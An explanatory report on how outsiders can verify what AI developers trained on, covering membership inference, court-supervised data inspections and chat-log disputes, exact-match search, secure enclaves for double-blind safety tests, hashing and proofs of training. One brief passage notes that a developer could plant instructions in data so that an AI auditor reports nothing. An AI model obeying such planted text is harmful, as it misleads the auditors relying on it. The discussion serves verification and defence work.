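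The signal is weak because a large model usually trains on a document only once or a few times. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) found that a model's memory of a passage peaks just after it has trained on that passage and then fades, and an outsider sees only the finished model. A model can also assign high probabilities to a book it never trained on, because the book contains stock phrases or because the training data included reviews that quote it. When Duan and colleagues tested several of these methods in 2024 on models with public training data, most did barely better than chance.

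Even a much better test would produce many false accusations. Suppose a developer used 100 of the 10,000 books a publisher checks. A test that detects half the used books and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 50 books correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about one accusation in eleven would be true.

A model that repeats several pages of a novel word for word provides much stronger evidence, although it may have learned them from a copy on someone else's website. If it does not repeat them, the novel's author learns little, because developers filter out such answers.

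### Reading training data in a locked room

Copyright lawsuits have given outsiders their closest look at closed training data. In 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for the authors Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay examine its training data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. According to Futurism, OpenAI had never let outsiders see the data. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up as AI Developer Ordered to Produce* (2025) suggests that courts see training data as central to whether a developer directly infringed copyright, and predicts that developers will keep resisting disclosure.

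The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the inspection rules that Anthropic agreed with the authors suing it. Inspectors would show photo identification, sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones outside. They could search the data with standard programming tools and ask Anthropic to install others. They could write down file names but not copy the files' contents. Anthropic's staff could watch from outside the room, but only to make sure that nobody copied anything.

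An inspector who wanted to use a passage in court would save it in a "Print Request" folder. Anthropic would then have five business days to hand over the passage or object, and a judge would settle any dispute the two sides could not resolve. The court filing would contain the few relevant pages, and the rest of the data would stay in the room.

A similar order covers data held by Microsoft and used in post-training OpenAI's models. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025) lets inspectors note statistics such as the number of matches, and run automated searches around the clock for several days. Automation is essential because training datasets can be too large for people to read. A person reading one document a minute without sleeping would need more than 7,000 years to finish the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's pretraining data.

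Most of what inspectors find stays under seal, but rulings have made some of it public. In June 2025, three months before Anthropic settled with the authors, the judge wrote that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Outsiders can't tell how much of this came from the secure room, because the authors' lawyers also had internal documents and testimony from Anthropic's staff.

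Inspection can go wrong even when nobody cheats. In November 2024, newspapers suing OpenAI told the court that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the search results produced by the newspapers' experts. By then, the experts had spent more than 150 hours on the searches. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original file names and folders, so the experts had to repeat a lot of the work.

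The inspectors also have to trust the developer to load the right data. A court gives them some protection, since it can question staff under oath and punish a company that hides evidence. A researcher inspecting data under a voluntary agreement has neither safeguard.

### The dispute over ChatGPT conversations

The newspapers also wanted to see ChatGPT's answers to its users, since an answer that repeated an article would help prove copying. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. That October, the two sides agreed to end the continuing duty in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation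 Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York.

By then they were arguing about 20 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI had drawn them at random from December 2022 to November 2024, leaving out business customers. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, but Wang refused. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she found that removing identifying details and limiting who could see the logs by court order protected users well enough.

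Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026) and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company began blocking answers that reproduced protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

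OpenAI's offer would have exposed far fewer people, but the newspapers could not have checked what OpenAI's search missed, such as an article with a few words changed. It might have been better to run the newspapers' own search program on OpenAI's machines and release only the matches, much as the inspection rules do for training data. The case for doing this is stronger with chat logs than with training data because the secrets belong to users, who were not parties to the lawsuit. Someone who told ChatGPT about their illness, job and small town may be recognisable even without a name.

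### Searching a dataset without copying it

People can search open training data without going to a locked room. Ai2's OlmoTrace takes an answer from an Olmo model and, within seconds, shows passages in the training data that match parts of it word for word. It uses an index called infini-gram, which lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a sentence, the computer looks at the middle of the list, works out which half the sentence must be in, and repeats the process on that half. This takes about 43 steps for 6 trillion tokens. The index needs about seven bytes per token, or 42 terabytes. Any large developer could easily afford that much storage.

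The tool finds only exact matches. It would miss a translation of an author's essay, and could miss a long quotation if a scanning error had changed one word.

A closed developer could offer such a search without letting anyone download the data. The search would need limits, because a patient user could recover a hidden document by entering its first few words, trying every possible next word and keeping whichever one matched. A rival could also enter sentences from specialised websites to learn which of those sites the developer had collected. Requiring long passages and limiting the number of searches would hinder both of them more than it would hinder an author checking for one book.

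But an author couldn't tell a false "no" from a true one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that addresses this. The developer first commits to a fixed dataset and model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. An auditor can then ask questions about either, and the developer attaches a mathematical proof to each answer.

Some questions are too vague for a word search, such as whether the data contains private medical records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested letting an AI system read sensitive material and release only a harmless conclusion, and estimated that this was one to four years away. The system would have to resist manipulation, since a developer could plant instructions in the data to report nothing.

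### Secret tests on secret models

Safety testers need to keep their questions secret, because questions that leak into training data spoil the test. They could protect the questions by running the model themselves, but developers rarely give them the weights. A secure enclave lets both sides run the test on a machine where neither can see what the other has supplied.

The enclave is a protected area of a computer whose chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe roughly these steps:

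1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side compares this with the fingerprint of software it trusts.
3. The developer sends its model and the tester sends its questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved. Either may hide part of its code, if the hidden part uses only functions that cannot send data out.
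5. The tester receives the overall results, and the enclave shuts down.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the software, first tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute. In place of real secrets, they used GPT-2, which is an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

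In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, 2026). AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions from the benchmark group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the weights and Google never saw the questions or answers.

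Users of an enclave must trust that the cloud company and the chip's maker will not work together against them. In this pilot, Google supplied both the model and the cloud, so the testers' protection from Google depended on the chip and on software they could examine. If the secret keys inside the chip leaked, the testers would lose that protection.

Testers who can't see the weights also can't tell whether the developer loaded the model its customers use. Cryptography may eventually help. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes verifiable inference, which proves that a particular answer came from a particular model. Keeping the test secret also makes safety problems harder to fix. If a question gets the model to explain how to make a weapon, the developer needs to see that question, so the tester has to reveal part of the test.

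The pilots used small models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) argued that the technique needed to become much more efficient before it would suit frontier models. The chips run less than 5% slower in this mode, but a frontier model needs many of them. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

### Random samples and substitute data

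An inspector with access to a dataset can check a general claim about it by reading a small random sample. Suppose a developer says that all its documents came from the sources it declared, but 1% of them did not. The chance that 300 random documents all look fine is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared document.

If the undeclared share is only 0.1%, the same confidence takes about 3,000 documents. A sample of 300 would miss all the undeclared documents 74% of the time. The size of the dataset makes almost no difference, so 3,000 documents are enough even for Olmo 3's 3.87 billion. But sampling only works if the inspector can recognise an undeclared document. It is also useless for finding one author's essay, because a sample of 3,000 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including it. The author would need to have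 the whole dataset searched.

The calculation also assumes that the inspector is sampling the real data. If the developer has deleted four million pirated books and presents what remains, every document will look fine, and a larger sample won't reveal the deletion.

A hash makes this kind of substitution much harder. It is a short string of characters calculated from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its dataset on 1 March, it cannot later present a different dataset as the one it had that day. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, although if the file is short or guessable, the developer should add random characters before hashing so that nobody can test guesses against the hash.

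An inspector can check that a single document was included without having the whole dataset. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes the usual method, a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each document, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, then publishes that hash. To prove that a document was included, the developer provides the document's hash and one neighbouring hash from each level. For 3.87 billion documents, that is 32 neighbouring hashes, or about a kilobyte.

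The developer must publish the final hash before the inspector chooses which documents to see, and preferably before training starts. A hash published after a lawsuit starts is worth much less. Once the inspector has chosen, the developer can produce each document with its proof, or explain why it can't. This would take little computing power, since one ordinary processor could probably hash all of Olmo 3's training text in about a day. None of the training-data laws in California or the EU requires developers to publish such a hash.

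A developer that publishes a redacted safety report could include a hash of the full text. If it later had to hand over the original, the regulator could use the hash to check that the company had not rewritten an embarrassing passage since publication.

### Proving that the declared data produced the model

A developer could still publish the hash of a clean dataset and train on a different one. Choi and colleagues proposed a way to check for this using the dataset, the training code and the copies of the weights that developers save during training.

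Training normally starts from random weights and processes documents in random order. Under the proposal, the developer must derive both from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character in one document then changes the starting weights and the entire order. This stops a developer from working backwards from a finished model to invent a dataset that fits it.

The verifier then uses the temporary memory that makes membership inference so unreliable on finished models. For each saved copy, it calculates

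memory score = average error on texts kept out of training − error on the document being checked

The score should jump in the first copy of the model saved after training on that document. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the document or faked the copy. The verifier can repeat a suspicious stretch of training and compare the resulting weights with those in the saved copy.

Checking 1% of the data this way costs about 1.3% as much as the original training, not counting any repeated stretches. For the largest Olmo 3 model, that would be around $36,000.

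The method is weakest against undeclared additions, because the verifier cannot test the model's memory of a document it doesn't know about. In experiments on a small GPT-2 model, adding 5% computer code to one of 18 stretches of training caused a visible jump in the weights. A few extra books would not, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training. The verifier must also see the data and the weights, so the method does not protect the developer's secrets.

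Later researchers have tried to fix these problems in different ways:

| Method | What it checks | Largest model tested | Cost | Does the auditor see the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 | That the declared data produced the model | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated stretches | Yes |
| *Training Witnesses*, 2026 | The same, including additions and omissions | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Only for some checks |
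| *ReplayAudit*, 2026 | That fine-tuning followed the agreed steps | 14 billion | Depends on how many steps the auditor repeats | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT*, 2026 | How well a fixed model does on the auditor's texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the parts measured | No |

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) tests a method that records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update and repeats a random 1% of the updates. The method caught nearly all attempts to add or remove enough data to meaningfully affect the model. But the practical version relies on a disguised program running on the developer's own machines and assumes that the developer cannot tamper with it, which is a lot to assume about a company with hundreds of expert engineers. A 19% slowdown could also add over $50 million to the cost of a $300 million training run, though nobody has measured the slowdown at that scale.

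In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a company fine-tunes a model for a client and seals its records before an auditor randomly chooses which steps to repeat. If the auditor repeats ten of 200 steps, it has a 5% chance of catching a single false step and a 41% chance of catching at least one of ten false steps. Concentrating on steps with unusual records cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests, but increased it by 38% in a third, where the cheating left the records looking normal.

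A zero-knowledge proof would protect secrets best. It lets an auditor confirm that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it, so a developer could in principle prove what it trained on while keeping the data private. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) outlines such a proof for fine-tuning, tied to a dataset that the developer has fixed in advance. Proving a whole training run still takes too long to be practical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment would take more than six months to prove.

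Liang and colleagues avoid most of this computation by proving something narrower. The developer commits to one version of its model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. This could show that a model refuses dangerous requests as often as its developer claims, but it can't show which data the developer used to train it. The auditor could choose an author's book as the test text, but even a reliable measurement of how well the model predicts the book is an unreliable clue to whether the developer trained on it.

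Even an affordable proof of training could expose a trade secret. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs conceal the data and the model but reveal the training process, which is often a trade secret, to the auditor, who needs it to check the proof.
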